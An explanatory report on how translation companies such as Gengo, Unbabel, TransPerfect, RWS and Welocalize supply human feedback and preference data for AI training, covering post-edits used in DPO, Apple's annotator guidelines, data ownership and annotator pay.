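### Offering the crowd to AI developers

Gengo began selling AI training data in June 2018 through a service called Gengo.ai. The service offered more than 25,000 contributors in 37 languages. Its tasks included sentiment analysis, chatbot training data, and scoring or correcting machine translations.

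According to Gengo, the idea came from existing customers. Charly Walther, who ran the product, told Harris (2018), in *Machine learning, crowdsourced data, and the birth of Gengo.ai*, that clients such as Amazon and Facebook had often used Gengo's linguists on AI projects. He argued that clients had to check quality themselves on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's open marketplace for small tasks, while Gengo already had systems for distributing and checking work. Walther had a commercial interest in this comparison, but Gengo did have a scoring system.

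The early projects were very different from translation. Gengo (2018) announced in September that its Japanese speakers had marked the names of people, places and organisations in more than 1,700 files of news articles. The client, Basis Technology, also ran trials of Arabic sentiment analysis and of sorting English documents by category. Another client wanted handwritten Japanese characters.

A careful native speaker could do any of these tasks without being a translator, and the English one needed no second language. In another project, which was closer to human feedback, people rated machine translations from Chinese into English so that a client could retrain its system. This work used a translator's skill, which most crowd workers lack.

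Lionbridge announced on 16 January 2019 that it had acquired Gengo, including Gengo.ai, in December 2018. Slator gives 16 January as the closing date. John Fennelly, then Lionbridge's chief executive, told Slator that Gengo AI "did factor heavily into our decision" and that he could imagine the AI business growing larger than localization. On 30 May, Lionbridge combined Gengo's data platform with its own annotation division as Lionbridge AI, which it later sold to TELUS International.

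Gengo is therefore better evidence for the translation account than Lionbridge's search raters. It recruited and tested people as translators, then offered their services to AI developers, which was part of the reason a buyer wanted the company. But the documented projects date from 2018, before there was much demand for judgements of chatbot responses.

### Unbabel's editors and the records they leave

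Gengo screened ordinary jobs to make sure that people, not machines, had translated them. Unbabel, by contrast, began every job with machine translation. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), human editors post-edit the result before it goes to the customer, so each job leaves a source text, a machine translation and a corrected version.

In *TOWER+* (2025), Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues used human corrections to train a family of language models at Unbabel. Earlier Tower models translated well but were poor at general conversation, and Tower+ was meant to do both well. The corrections were used in the third of four training stages, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

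A reward model chose the better and worse responses to general questions. Only the translation pairs included human judgements, which came from professional linguists. Some linguists had corrected translations by Tower v2, an earlier model, and the researchers counted each corrected version as preferred to the original. Others had compared alternative translations during quality checks of earlier Tower models, and the researchers reused those comparisons unchanged. For each remaining pair, software scored 24 candidate translations and picked a good one and a bad one.

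Once a customer has paid for a correction, using it as a preference judgement costs almost nothing extra. Rei and colleagues note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 did much the same outside translation, with experts' edits of the model's general responses.

### One correction, step by step

A sentence pair in *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) shows how a correction can train a model. In the English source, the Patriots condemned a man "as a coward and turncoat". The machine's German version ended "als Feigling und Turncoat", leaving the last word in English. The editor changed "Turncoat" to "Verräter" (traitor) and kept the rest.

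The prompt is the instruction to translate the English sentence. The preferred response is the German with "Verräter", and the rejected response is the German with "Turncoat". A common method called direct preference optimization (DPO) can then train the language model on the pair without a separate reward model. Its penalty is:

−log sigmoid(β × [gain(edited) − gain(raw)])

A response's "gain" is the change in its log probability under the model since training began. The constant β, which Pokharel and colleagues set at 0.1, controls how strongly the penalty reacts. Both gains are zero at the start, so the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69.

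A model generates a sentence one piece at a time, and the log-probability of the sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces. The two German versions are identical up to the last word, so the terms for the earlier pieces cancel out. Suppose training raises the chance of "Verräter" at that point from 10% to 30% and lowers the chance of "Turncoat" from 40% to 20%. Tripling one and halving the other gives a difference in gains of log 6, or about 1.79, and the penalty falls to about 0.61. The comparison directs nearly all of the training to the word that was wrong, even though the editor never explained the change.

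Tower+ used weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs the model would be likely to write itself. Rei and colleagues saw little or no improvement in translation with ordinary DPO.

### What the corrections changed in Tower+

The description of the third stage doesn't include the number of edits or comparisons. The stage improved translation, conversation and instruction following in a nine-billion-parameter model. But it combined the linguists' judgements with machine-generated ones, and the experiments tested them together, so they don't show whether the linguists' judgements contributed to the improvement.

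The finished models' results don't show how much corrections to translations helped, either. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 83.3 for translation across 15 languages, slightly below Tower v2's 83.9. Rei and colleagues attribute this to the model they started from, Qwen 2.5, which is weaker in many languages. In conversation, the win rate against Qwen 2.5 rose from 4% for Tower v2 to 54.5%. Corrections to translations are unlikely to explain much of that gain, since the new training data also contained far more general material.

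The researchers used the translation pairs again in the fourth stage, where they rewarded the model for picking the better of two translations. This stage did not measurably improve the model's translations.

All of these scores come from automatic metrics or language models acting as judges. The main translation metric, XCOMET, is in the same family as the metric that selected some of the training pairs, so part of any gain might come from learning to score well on that family of metrics. Rei and colleagues rely on an earlier paper by Nathaniel Berger and others for evidence that post-edits improve translation.

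### Does an edit reveal a preference?

Sometimes it clearly does. In another of Pokharel and colleagues' examples, the machine's Turkish was garbled, the editor rewrote most of the sentence, and nobody would choose the original.

An unchanged sentence is harder to interpret. In one of their German pairs, both sides are identical because the editor changed nothing. The English phrase "bails him out" is translated as the German for "rescues him", which is right if the woman helped him out of trouble but wrong if she paid his bail. The editor may have checked and approved the wording, or may have thought it good enough and moved on. Such a pair provides no training signal for DPO, since the two gains are always equal.

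Editors paid by the word also have a reason to leave an acceptable sentence alone. Unbabel's 2025 terms promise hourly pay instead, which weakens that incentive, but each job also had a deadline. Unbabel could suspend payment if a customer complained of inaccuracies, so its editors had the strongest reason to fix mistakes that a customer would notice. Crowd workers tend to be lenient towards machine translation and may leave even more unchanged.

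A missed fault does limited harm under DPO. It appears in both versions, so its effect largely cancels out and the model doesn't learn to avoid it. The risk is greater with methods that also train the model to imitate the preferred response, because they make the fault more likely.

Changes made for a particular client could mislead a model more. Suppose a gym chain's style guide requires "members" where most businesses would write "customers". The machine writes the usual German word, "Kunden", and the editor replaces it with "Mitglieder". If the training prompt includes the style guide, the model can learn to follow instructions, but if the prompt asks only for a German translation, the model learns that "Mitglieder" is the better word for customers, which would be wrong for a shop.

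The comparisons from Unbabel's quality checks avoid some of these problems because linguists say which of two translations they prefer. An edit shows only that one person, working for a particular client, replaced one version with another.

### CAPO: 100 corrections for each language

Pokharel and colleagues applied the idea outside translation companies. They made preference pairs from two existing post-editing datasets that had been collected for other purposes. DivEMT supplied translations from English into Arabic, Italian, Dutch, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, and MLQE-PE supplied German and Chinese. They kept only texts longer than 50 characters and used 100 pairs for each language, or 800 in all, to train an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama. They set aside another 800 pairs for evaluation and 800 for tuning.

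Their method, CAPO, changes the DPO formula by dropping the comparison with the model's starting point and adding a term based on the ratio of the two log-probabilities. This term should make the model learn more from clear preferences and less from doubtful ones. On the evaluation pairs, CAPO ranked the edited version above the raw one 16% more often than DPO did. In the "Turncoat" example, the original Llama scored the edited version 3.72 points below the raw one. DPO reduced the gap to 0.26 points, while CAPO scored the edited version 5.75 points above the raw one.

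Pokharel and colleagues' explanation of the extra term doesn't match the printed formula. Log-probabilities are negative, so if the edited version has a log-probability of −10 and the raw version −20, the model gives the edit a much higher probability, but the ratio is 0.5. If the values are swapped, the ratio is 2. The term therefore grows when the model ranks the pair wrongly, the opposite of what they describe.

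They also tested whether corrected translations would make a model better at conversation. GPT-4 Turbo scored responses to 80 prompts in each language on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Language | Original Llama | After DPO | After CAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 7.39 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
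| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 7.40 |

French, Spanish and Japanese improved under CAPO even though none of the training pairs were in those languages. German got worse despite having 100 pairs. DPO, trained on the same corrections, raised the average by only 0.06, so the corrections seem to have helped little without the new formula.

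The results for summaries are less certain. GPT-4o compared 50 summaries in each language, and in some of its clearer wins over DPO, CAPO won around 56% of the comparisons, or 28 out of 50. If the two methods were equally good, CAPO would still do at least that well by chance about one time in four.

Still, 800 old corrections is a small number, and someone had already paid for them. A language service provider that has kept years of post-edits has far more, in languages where new preference judgements would be expensive to collect. Whether it may use them depends on its contracts.

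### Who owns the work

TransPerfect (2025) announced on 22 August that it had acquired Unbabel. Its lawyers at Baker Botts (2025) say the purchase covered "key assets", including the platform, the language models, customer relationships and some employees. Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, mentioned negotiations with "three or four potential buyers" in ECO News' *US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*. TransPerfect's president told Slator, in *TransPerfect buys Unbabel*, that the combined research teams would develop the Tower models further.

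Under Unbabel's 2025 terms, editors gave the company a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to store and use their translations, including for research and development. An editor therefore earns the hourly rate only once, however many models are later trained on the correction. It is less clear whether these terms covered the corrections in Tower+, because Rei and colleagues identify the people who made them only as professional linguists.

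Gengo's customers got the rights to a translation when they approved it, but Gengo's *Terms of Service* (2017) let the company and its partners use both the source text and the translation to improve machine learning systems and develop new products. Lilt, another company that combines machine translation with human linguists, goes further. Its *Linguist Independent Contractor Agreement* requires linguists to hand over all rights in everything they produce for the company.

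These contracts establish legal permission, but they can't show how many translators read the clause, understood that their corrections might train a model, or could have refused it and kept the work. Gengo's wording is the most explicit of the three because it mentions machine translation and machine learning.

In *Research Questions and a Proposal for the Future Governance of Translation Data*, Moorkens and Lewis treat translations as a shared resource, because machine translation depends on pooling large numbers of them, and ask how that resource should be governed. The platforms' contracts instead assign ownership to the company or its customer. When TransPerfect acquired Unbabel's models, it also acquired whatever they had learned from linguists' corrections.

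## TransPerfect in Barcelona: applying Apple's guidelines

TransPerfect was already supplying human feedback when it bought Unbabel's models in August 2025. The following month, Politico reported that about 200 people in TransPerfect's Barcelona office were evaluating responses from Apple's AI models. Politico had seen two versions of the evaluators' guidelines, one from 2024 and one that Apple issued in March 2025, and their rules differed on several political subjects.

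A language company was a sensible choice if Apple wanted speakers of many languages in one place. But Apple wrote the rules they judged by, so a Polish speaker's judgments did not necessarily reflect a Polish point of view.

### Office jobs with daily targets

Each annotator evaluated around thirty prompts a day, according to iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch*, which summarises Politico's report. They flagged responses that were discriminatory, revealed copyrighted content or touched on controversial subjects. They could not bring phones into the office or discuss the project outside it. Nobody told them that the client was Apple, though the company's name appeared dozens of times in the guidelines.

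Thirty prompts in an eight-hour day leaves 16 minutes for each, far more than the three minutes that some Bard raters had. At that rate, 200 people would handle 6,000 prompts a day and pass the 33,000 used to train InstructGPT's reward model within six working days. The number of different prompts was probably lower, because several people may have judged the same one.

TransPerfect recruits for this kind of work through its data division, DataForce. TransPerfect's *Language Data Annotator*, a job notice from 19 September 2025, offers a Polish speaker a full-time temporary job in the Barcelona office. The annotator must meet daily targets and quality standards, write prompts that imitate real users, and review text with sensitive content, but no images or videos. Candidates need excellent written Polish, familiarity with Polish current affairs, and enough English to understand the guidelines.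 TransPerfect's *Hebrew Language Data Annotator* offers a renewable temporary contract. The work includes evaluating people's requests to a virtual assistant and reporting errors in its responses.

Neither notice names Apple or states a wage. The employer, the city and the tasks match Politico's description, but both notices also mention speech recognition, so some of these annotators may have worked on other projects.

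Neither notice requires translation experience. The Polish one requires a bachelor's degree, with no subject specified, or equivalent professional experience. A Polish speaker with a history degree could therefore apply, but would need two years of full-time translating to qualify as a translator under ISO 17100.

DataForce also hires freelancers on terms closer to those of the translation trade. TransPerfect DataForce's *Italian Annotator (Remote)*, for example, offers up to 30 hours of work at home over about a week, removing personal information from transcripts. The Barcelona jobs, with fixed hours, a supervisor and daily targets, look more like outsourced customer service, which TransPerfect also sells. In August 2026 TransPerfect (2026) called itself the world's largest provider of "language and AI solutions for global business", including contact centres. Its experience as a language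 company probably helped it find Polish and Hebrew speakers, but it could have learned to run an office like this from its contact centres.

### Rating a response by Apple's rules

The fullest public description of how Apple wants vendors' annotators to judge comes from a different leak. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarises a 170-page Apple document marked for vendors and dated 27 January 2025, but doesn't identify a vendor. According to the Apple news site AppleInsider, the document Politico reported on is 125 pages long, so the two leaks may come from separate sets of guidelines.

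The annotator first decides whether the user's request is clear and appropriate, then rates each response on instruction following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Finally, the annotator judges whether one response is much better, better or slightly better than the other, or whether they are the same.

Suppose a user in Britain asks for the offside rule in 100 words. Response A takes 104 words and calls the game football. Response B takes exactly 100 and calls it soccer. The guidelines allow the length to be off by about 5%, so A follows the instruction fully, while "soccer" counts as a mistake for a British user. A should win if both explanations are correct, but B should win if A gets part of the rule wrong, because the guidelines rank truthful answers above misleading ones, however well written.

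The rating software enforces some of this. It blocks annotators from rating a response "highly satisfying" if they have marked it as less than fully truthful, too wordy or even slightly harmful, however minor they think the flaw is.

Harm overrides everything else. The harm categories include intolerance, disinformation and dangerous advice, but also "Apple brand", which covers the company's advertising, news, people and products. A response that fits any category counts as clearly harmful even if it is true. Read literally, this rule would make an accurate answer about an iPhone's battery life harmful. Apple may only want such responses set aside for separate review. But if the ratings went straight into a reward model, the model would learn to give low scores to true statements about Apple.

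### What changed by March 2025

Politico compared the two versions of the guidelines and found removals and additions. The table combines the summaries in AppleInsider and 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*.

| Subject | 2024 version | March 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intolerance | A section defining it | No such section, but a note that discrimination is harmful |
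| Systemic racism | Included | Left out |
| Diversity policies, vaccines, elections | Not on the list of sensitive subjects | On the list |
| Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan | Not named, though the list had a general entry for disputed territories | On the list by name |
| LGBTQ+ rights, gun control | On the list | On the list |
| The word "radical" in a political context | Discriminatory | Inflammatory |
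| Mentions of Donald Trump | 3 | 11 |

According to AppleInsider, annotators must look more closely at responses on subjects labelled "sensitive" or "controversial" and expect more context and evidence. The label does not indicate which side to favour. Naming Crimea may have changed little, since the old list already covered disputed territories. The label on diversity policies matters more, because a response that simply recommends them would now do worse against one that sets out the disagreement.

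The March version also required closer attention to what the models said about Trump's supporters and about Apple. Annotators had to be careful with any mention of Tim Cook, other senior executives or Steve Jobs, according to iThinkDifferent. New passages covered long-term risks, such as users becoming emotionally attached to an AI system, but offered no solutions.

9to5Mac reports that the extra detail on Trump did not change the models' intended behaviour towards him. The title of MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) makes the change sound bigger, suggesting that Apple had taught its models a new way to talk about the president.

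Apple probably began protecting its own name before Trump returned to office. The January document already had the "Apple brand" category. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates an earlier version to 23 September 2024, six weeks before the US election, and reports no huge changes between the two.

### What Apple and TransPerfect denied

Apple told Politico that its Responsible AI principles "guide every step from training to evaluation", and that claims it had changed this approach or policy were "completely false". It said it trains its own models and works with outside vendors to evaluate them on structured topics, including sensitive ones, so that they handle a wide range of requests responsibly. Apple said it uses its principles to shape these topics, which it updates regularly to improve the models.

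Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's president and co-chief executive, also called the claims "completely false", though Politico noted that he did not specify which claims he meant. He said that TransPerfect had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the past year and that "none of these changed any policy, which has remained consistent".

Both statements, as 9to5Mac quotes them, deny a change of policy, but neither disputes any particular edit. AppleInsider agrees that the edits did not change policy, arguing that Apple was only keeping its list of concerns up to date and has continued to back diversity programmes in public. It also warns that anonymous sources often have a grievance.

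This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Apple wanted to please Trump. Two versions of a document can show that the rules changed, but not why, and some of the edits may have been made one at a time in updates between the two. The two versions also can't show whether Apple's models began to answer differently.

The distinction between policy and guidelines matters much less for the feedback, because annotators in Barcelona see Apple's principles only through the task instructions. If those instructions stop defining intolerance, annotators have to use their own definition or rely on the shorter note about discrimination, and their ratings may change even if Apple's principles do not.

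It is also uncertain whether Apple used these ratings to train its models or only to test them. Its statement mentions evaluation, much as Google's did for Bard. In a summary of its training data, Apple (2026) lists data "licensed or purchased from third parties", which could include a vendor's ratings, but the summary doesn't mention them. TransPerfect's Hebrew notice says that annotators will create and refine language data to train a model, but doesn't say whose model it is.

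### How a shared rule replaces local opinion

Annotators apply the buyer's guidelines much as translators follow a client's style guide, except that the guidelines can cover politics as well as vocabulary.

Suppose users ask in Polish and in Hebrew whether companies should set diversity targets. Response A recommends them, and response B gives arguments and evidence on both sides. Based on their own preferences, 70% of the Polish annotators and 40% of the Hebrew-speaking ones would choose A. But under the guidelines the subject is sensitive and responses should give more context, which favours B. If annotators follow the guidelines in 90% of comparisons and their own preferences in the rest, they choose A in 7% of the Polish comparisons and 4% of the Hebrew ones, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from 30 percentage points to three.

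The reward model would then score B higher than A by about 2.6 points in Polish and 3.2 in Hebrew. Without the rule, A would have led by about 0.8 points in Polish. The rule would reverse the Polish result without changing any annotator's mind about diversity targets, and the developer could still describe that result as feedback from Polish speakers.

Annotators in Barcelona may not be typical of people in their home countries. The on-site requirement limits the job to people who live in the city or will move there, and a Pole who has settled in Spain may have different views from one who stayed in Poland.

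The ratings still require local knowledge, though this has little to do with the annotator's politics. The January guidelines ask annotators to check spelling, idiom, units and currency against the user's locale, and to reject answers that refer to the wrong country's institutions, such as advice about the American tax agency for a British taxpayer. They also warn against tailoring answers too closely to the locale. A Canadian who asks for a reading list, for example, should not receive only Canadian authors.

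Annotators can also use some of their own judgment. Search Engine Land reports that when two responses are close, the guidelines suggest annotators ask themselves "which response would YOU rather receive?" According to the Polish notice, annotators also write their own prompts. If they ask about Polish pensions or Polish history, they bring those subjects into the data, even though they judge the answers by Apple's rules.

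The guidelines are in English, so annotators working in other languages have to decide how the rules apply, perhaps without anyone checking their decisions. A rule about the word "radical" was presumably written with American politics in mind. A Polish annotator has to decide whether it also applies to "radykalny" in an argument about Polish politics, and two careful annotators could disagree. An experienced translator might be good at spotting this kind of problem, but the job notices don't require translation experience.

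### The case for common rules

A developer has good reasons to want everyone to follow the same guidelines. If Polish annotators give a model's responses an average of 2.8 out of 4 and Hebrew-speaking annotators give 3.2, the model may write worse in Polish, or the Polish annotators may be stricter. Shared definitions of "truthful" and "highly satisfying" make the first explanation easier to test. They also limit the influence of individual prejudice. An annotator who dislikes a minority must still mark a hateful response as harmful, as most users would want.

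This argument is strongest for factual accuracy, language and obvious harm, and weaker for subjects on which reasonable people in different countries disagree, because there the buyer's rule settles the question for all of them. A developer that wanted to know what Poles think of an answer about elections would have to let them judge it without the rule and keep their judgements separate from everyone else's.

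Frequent revisions also make ratings harder to compare. At seventy updates a year, the rules change about every five days, so ratings collected over two months could span a dozen versions. Apple can allow for the changes if it records which version applied to each rating. Otherwise, a reward model will treat conflicts between ratings made under old and new rules as ordinary disagreement between annotators.

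### Pay disputes and the loss of Apple's contract

In its Polish notice, TransPerfect says it supplies data for "Human-Machine Interaction" to some of the world's most prestigious technology companies, but it doesn't name them. A TransPerfect web page addressed to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reads as a sales pitch and doesn't prove that Anthropic is a customer.

In *This is Capitalism*, Luciana (2026), one of Apple's outsourced annotators in Spain, draws on her own experience and on interviews with colleagues. She does not name her employer, which may or may not be TransPerfect. She describes monotonous work, impossible productivity targets and pay that differs by "language markets", which she calls illegal. Workers have responded with refusals, lawsuits and union organising. She also accuses Apple of playing outsourcing companies off against each other to get lower prices.

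Gengo set its rates partly by its translators' cost of living, but that reason does not apply when everyone works in the same country. Unequal pay could also affect the feedback. If annotators in the worst-paid language leave sooner, less experienced people will rate the responses in that language, and their ratings may contain more random errors.

In September 2026, Europa Press' *Demandante de Meta relaciona despidos en Barcelona al "aluvión" de casos* (2026) reported a similar complaint from a claimant against Meta, who linked redundancies in Barcelona to a flood of language discrimination cases. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) makes a wider complaint about the power of large buyers over the people who label and clean AI data.

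On 9 October 2026, Economía Digital's *TransPerfect ejecuta un ERE para 266 trabajadores tras perder el contrato* reported that TransPerfect was making 266 people redundant, a quarter of a workforce of 1,054, after losing its contract to train Apple's AI. Barcelona lost 208 jobs, Madrid lost 41, and the rest were in four other places. The Barcelona figure is close to the 200 annotators Politico had counted there a year earlier, so most of that team may have lost their jobs, although the cuts could also include managers and people on other projects.

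Appen was in the same position when Google ended its contract in 2024. Customer service companies face this risk too. TDCX, a Singaporean outsourcing company, planned to cut up to 141 of about 270 jobs in Barcelona after its contracts with TikTok and LinkedIn ended (Eurofound, 2026). Temporary contracts make it easier for a vendor to cut staff when a client leaves, and they put much of the risk on the annotators.

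It isn't clear why Apple took the work away. AFP's *Apple takes another shot at AI, turns to Google for help* (2026) reported that Apple had turned to Google four months earlier for help with new AI features for the iPhone, so it may have needed fewer ratings of its own models. It may equally have found a cheaper vendor, which would fit Luciana's account of how Apple bargains. In that case, another group of Polish and Hebrew speakers would have to learn Apple's rules.

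## RWS and Welocalize: what language companies pay for AI training work

TransPerfect's notices for its Barcelona office didn't state a wage. Two of its large competitors, RWS in Britain and Welocalize in the United States, advertise hourly rates for AI training work, and both came last in comparisons that a job site published in December 2026. Low pay could affect human feedback by making annotators careless, or by moving the work to countries where people judge language differently. The evidence on carelessness is mixed. There is little evidence for the best-known example of a regional effect, the claim that annotators' location explains ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve".

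### What the two companies sell

RWS sells AI training data under the name TrainAI. Its services include annotation in many languages, human feedback, safety and bias tests, and checks on synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. The company claims a network of 250,000 data specialists, language experts and subject experts in its *Half Year Report for the Six Months ended 31 March 2026* (2026). The number covers the whole RWS group and doesn't show how many of these people are working at any one time.

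RWS doesn't publish TrainAI's revenue, but a range can be estimated from its segment results. TrainAI belongs to a segment called Generate, along with software for managing documents. Generate's revenue was £68.7 million in the six months to March 2025 and £99.4 million in the same period a year later. RWS attributes the growth to TrainAI and reports weaker results from the software, so TrainAI's revenue probably grew by at least the full £30.7 million. TrainAI's revenue in the six months to March 2026 was therefore between about £31 million and £99 million, or 9% to 28% of RWS's total of £360.3 million. Localization brought in £210.1 million, 7% less than a year earlier.

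RWS changed how it described itself as this business grew. In October 2025, its *Year End Trading Statement and Notice of Results* (2025) called it "a content solutions company" and attributed growth in its language division to TrainAI. Six weeks later, its *Results for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025) called it "a global AI solutions company".

RWS attributes the new revenue to only two buyers, an existing client that ordered an extra programme and a new client for which it has begun work. It calls the revenue from the extra programme "exceptional" and expects the group's growth to slow in the second half of the year. TrainAI could therefore shrink as suddenly as Appen did when it lost Google as a client.

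TrainAI also has a lower gross margin than the rest of RWS, which helped pull the group's margin down from 43.3% to 41.6%. A lower margin means direct costs, including annotators' pay, take up a larger share of what the client pays. A low hourly rate at TrainAI may therefore be due to low client spending rather than RWS keeping an unusually large share of the money.

Welocalize is privately owned and doesn't publish accounts like these. Welocalize (2024) announced its data brand, Welo Data, in May 2024 as a new name for services it already sold to technology companies. MultiLingual has since reported that Welo Data launched its own platform for producing data, and that the wider group claims more than 2,000 clients and 300 languages. Welo Data recruits for specific combinations of language and country. One Welocalize job notice is for a "Ukrainian talent hub in Poland", and a similar one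 is for Romanian speakers in Romania.

### Is annotation an extension of localization?

In RWS's *From translation to intelligence* (2026), Lou Salmen, who runs sales for TrainAI, argues that localization teams already set quality standards across languages, keep glossaries and coordinate linguists in different time zones. He compares checking a model's responses to reviewing a translation, and a good reference dataset to an approved translation memory. He adds that in TrainAI's own tests, leading models were more accurate and fluent in English than in languages with less training data, so developers need people who know those languages.

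This is a sales page, but the part about organisation is plausible, because a company that can find a Finnish reviser at short notice can probably find a Finnish annotator.

The comparison with reviewing is weaker. A reviser can find a translator's errors by checking the original text, but an annotator comparing two answers about tenancy law has no original and needs to know some law. A preference dataset also differs from a translation memory, which stores an approved version of each sentence. If four annotators prefer one response and three prefer the other, the developer may want to know that three disagreed. Salmen concedes that localization teams often haven't yet applied their skills to AI training.

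### Legal work at $20 or $141 an hour

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median hourly rate advertised on each vendor's public job board. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated rate. For law, the medians of 11 vendors ranged from $20 at RWS's TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO. For law, medicine and finance together, the median was $12 at Welo Data and $300 at Surge AI, which had supplied most of the data for OpenAI's WebGPT.

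| Kind of work | Lowest median | Highest median | Highest divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law, medicine and finance, all countries | $12 (Welo Data) | $300 (Surge AI) | 25 |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) | 12.5 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 10 |
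| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 4.9 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 3.7 |

AITraining.jobs attributes part of the pay gap between Welo Data and Surge AI to the different countries where they hire. Counting only roles open to US residents halves the gap, because the lowest rate is then $24, at another company.

Still, geography can't explain all of the difference in pay between vendors. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor advertises 3.8 times as much as the worst-paying one. For roles open to US residents, the ratio is 4.35, so the typical gap doesn't shrink when the comparison is limited to jobs open to people in the same country.

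The categories are also broad. "Law, medicine and finance" could include a surgeon who writes difficult exam questions and a bookkeeper who labels invoices. If Surge AI advertises mainly for people like the surgeon and Welo Data for people like the bookkeeper, much of the pay gap comes from differences in the work.

Advertised rates also don't show what workers earn, since a company offering a $300 job may reject most applicants or give those it accepts only a few hours. Beside a notice from TransPerfect DataForce, the site discloses that it may earn a commission when readers sign up through some of its links, and that it gives more weight to roles from vendors that pay referral fees when it orders its listings. This doesn't necessarily affect the medians, but the site benefits when AI training looks lucrative.

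### How pay by locale works

Rates vary by vendor as well as by language. For English, the language listed most often, median rates ranged from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr.

A vendor that pays by locale sets a separate rate for each combination of language and country, usually taking into account what people there could earn elsewhere. Suppose it pays English speakers $6 an hour in one country and $18 in another, and a developer wants 10,000 English preference judgements. If annotators make ten judgements an hour, the work would cost the vendor $6,000 in the first country and $18,000 in the second. Unless the developer specifies where annotators should live, the vendor has a reason to hire in the first country.

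The vendor has less choice with Finnish, since most speakers live in one country. Pay by locale is therefore most likely to change who does the judging in languages spoken in both rich and poor countries, such as English, Spanish, French and Arabic.

Other companies advertise the same pay in several countries. Inference Jobs' *Language AI Training Jobs* lists jobs at the AI developer xAI that pay $35 to $45 an hour worldwide for Tagalog, Thai and Japanese. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research and AI tasks, advertised about $30 an hour for advanced Japanese in the United States, and Inference Jobs lists the same rate for Japan and Canada. American listings on ZipRecruiter for Hindi and Urdu speakers also offer $30, but applicants must be fluent in English too. By comparison, the TransPerfect DataForce redaction job for Italian speakers in Italy pays $11.

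The next table converts hourly rates into rates per word so they can be compared with translation rates. It uses 300 words an hour for translating from scratch and, as an illustration, 600 for post-editing.

| Hourly rate for AI work | Equivalent per word, translating | Equivalent per word, post-editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $11 (TransPerfect DataForce, Italian) | 3.7 cents | 1.8 cents |
| $20 (RWS TrainAI Community, law) | 6.7 cents | 3.3 cents |
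| $30 (Prolific, Japanese) | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| $40 (xAI, middle of its range) | 13.3 cents | 6.7 cents |

At 300 words an hour, Gengo's older rates of three and eight cents a word come to $9 and $24 an hour. The Italian job pays a little more than the lower Gengo rate, and xAI pays more than both Gengo rates. A translator whose rate falls from ten cents a word to seven after discounts for repeated text would earn $21 an hour, about the same as TrainAI's median for law.

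Hourly pay also removes the per-word penalty for taking care, unless the vendor sets a time limit for each task, as Google's raters had.

### Who takes the work, and the hours that nobody pays for

In a reader poll reported in Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators*, 47.6% of respondents said their companies did no AI data work, 33.4% said they were somewhat active and 19.0% said they were very active. The poll covers only companies whose staff read the trade press, and it doesn't measure how many individual translators have taken AI work or whether the extra income makes up for any translation work they have lost. RWS's falling localization revenue doesn't answer these questions either, because a company can lose revenue to lower prices, competitors or machine translation, and each affects translators differently.

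Translators who take AI work can expect some unpaid time. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said their time in training and meetings was mostly unpaid. A language worker in Portugal estimated that unpaid work brought the true rate down to around $4 an hour, and an American estimated less than $5. These are only a few people's estimates, but they show how far earnings can fall below an advertised rate.

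Short projects make the problem worse. The Italian job is limited to 30 hours, so it pays at most $330. If an annotator spends six unpaid hours finding the job, applying and learning the guidelines, the real rate falls to $9.17 an hour. On a 300-hour project, the same six hours would reduce the rate by only 22 cents. TransPerfect DataForce pays for remote projects after a quality check, and in its examples the wait is two or six weeks. An annotator may therefore need the next project before being paid for the last one.

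This instability affects the feedback as well as the annotators. Annotators who work for a week have little time to learn the guidelines, and those who expect no further projects have less reason to protect their record.

### Does better pay produce better work?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). Researchers randomly assigned 800 crowd workers to four groups of 200, each with a different payment scheme, and asked them to spot the differences between pictures. Workers who could earn more did better work. About the same proportion finished in every group, so the results don't simply reflect weaker workers dropping out.

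The researchers also tested why people took more care. If gratitude were the reason, an unexpected bonus should have had an extra effect, but it didn't. The researchers concluded that people took more care because they thought good work was more likely to be accepted and earn them the higher pay.

This explanation suggests that higher pay works best when someone checks the result. Spotting differences is a task with right answers, but there may be no right answer when an annotator chooses between two acceptable chatbot responses. If annotators expect the vendor to compare every choice with the majority's, higher pay might lead them to guess what the majority will say, which would raise agreement without making their judgements more honest.

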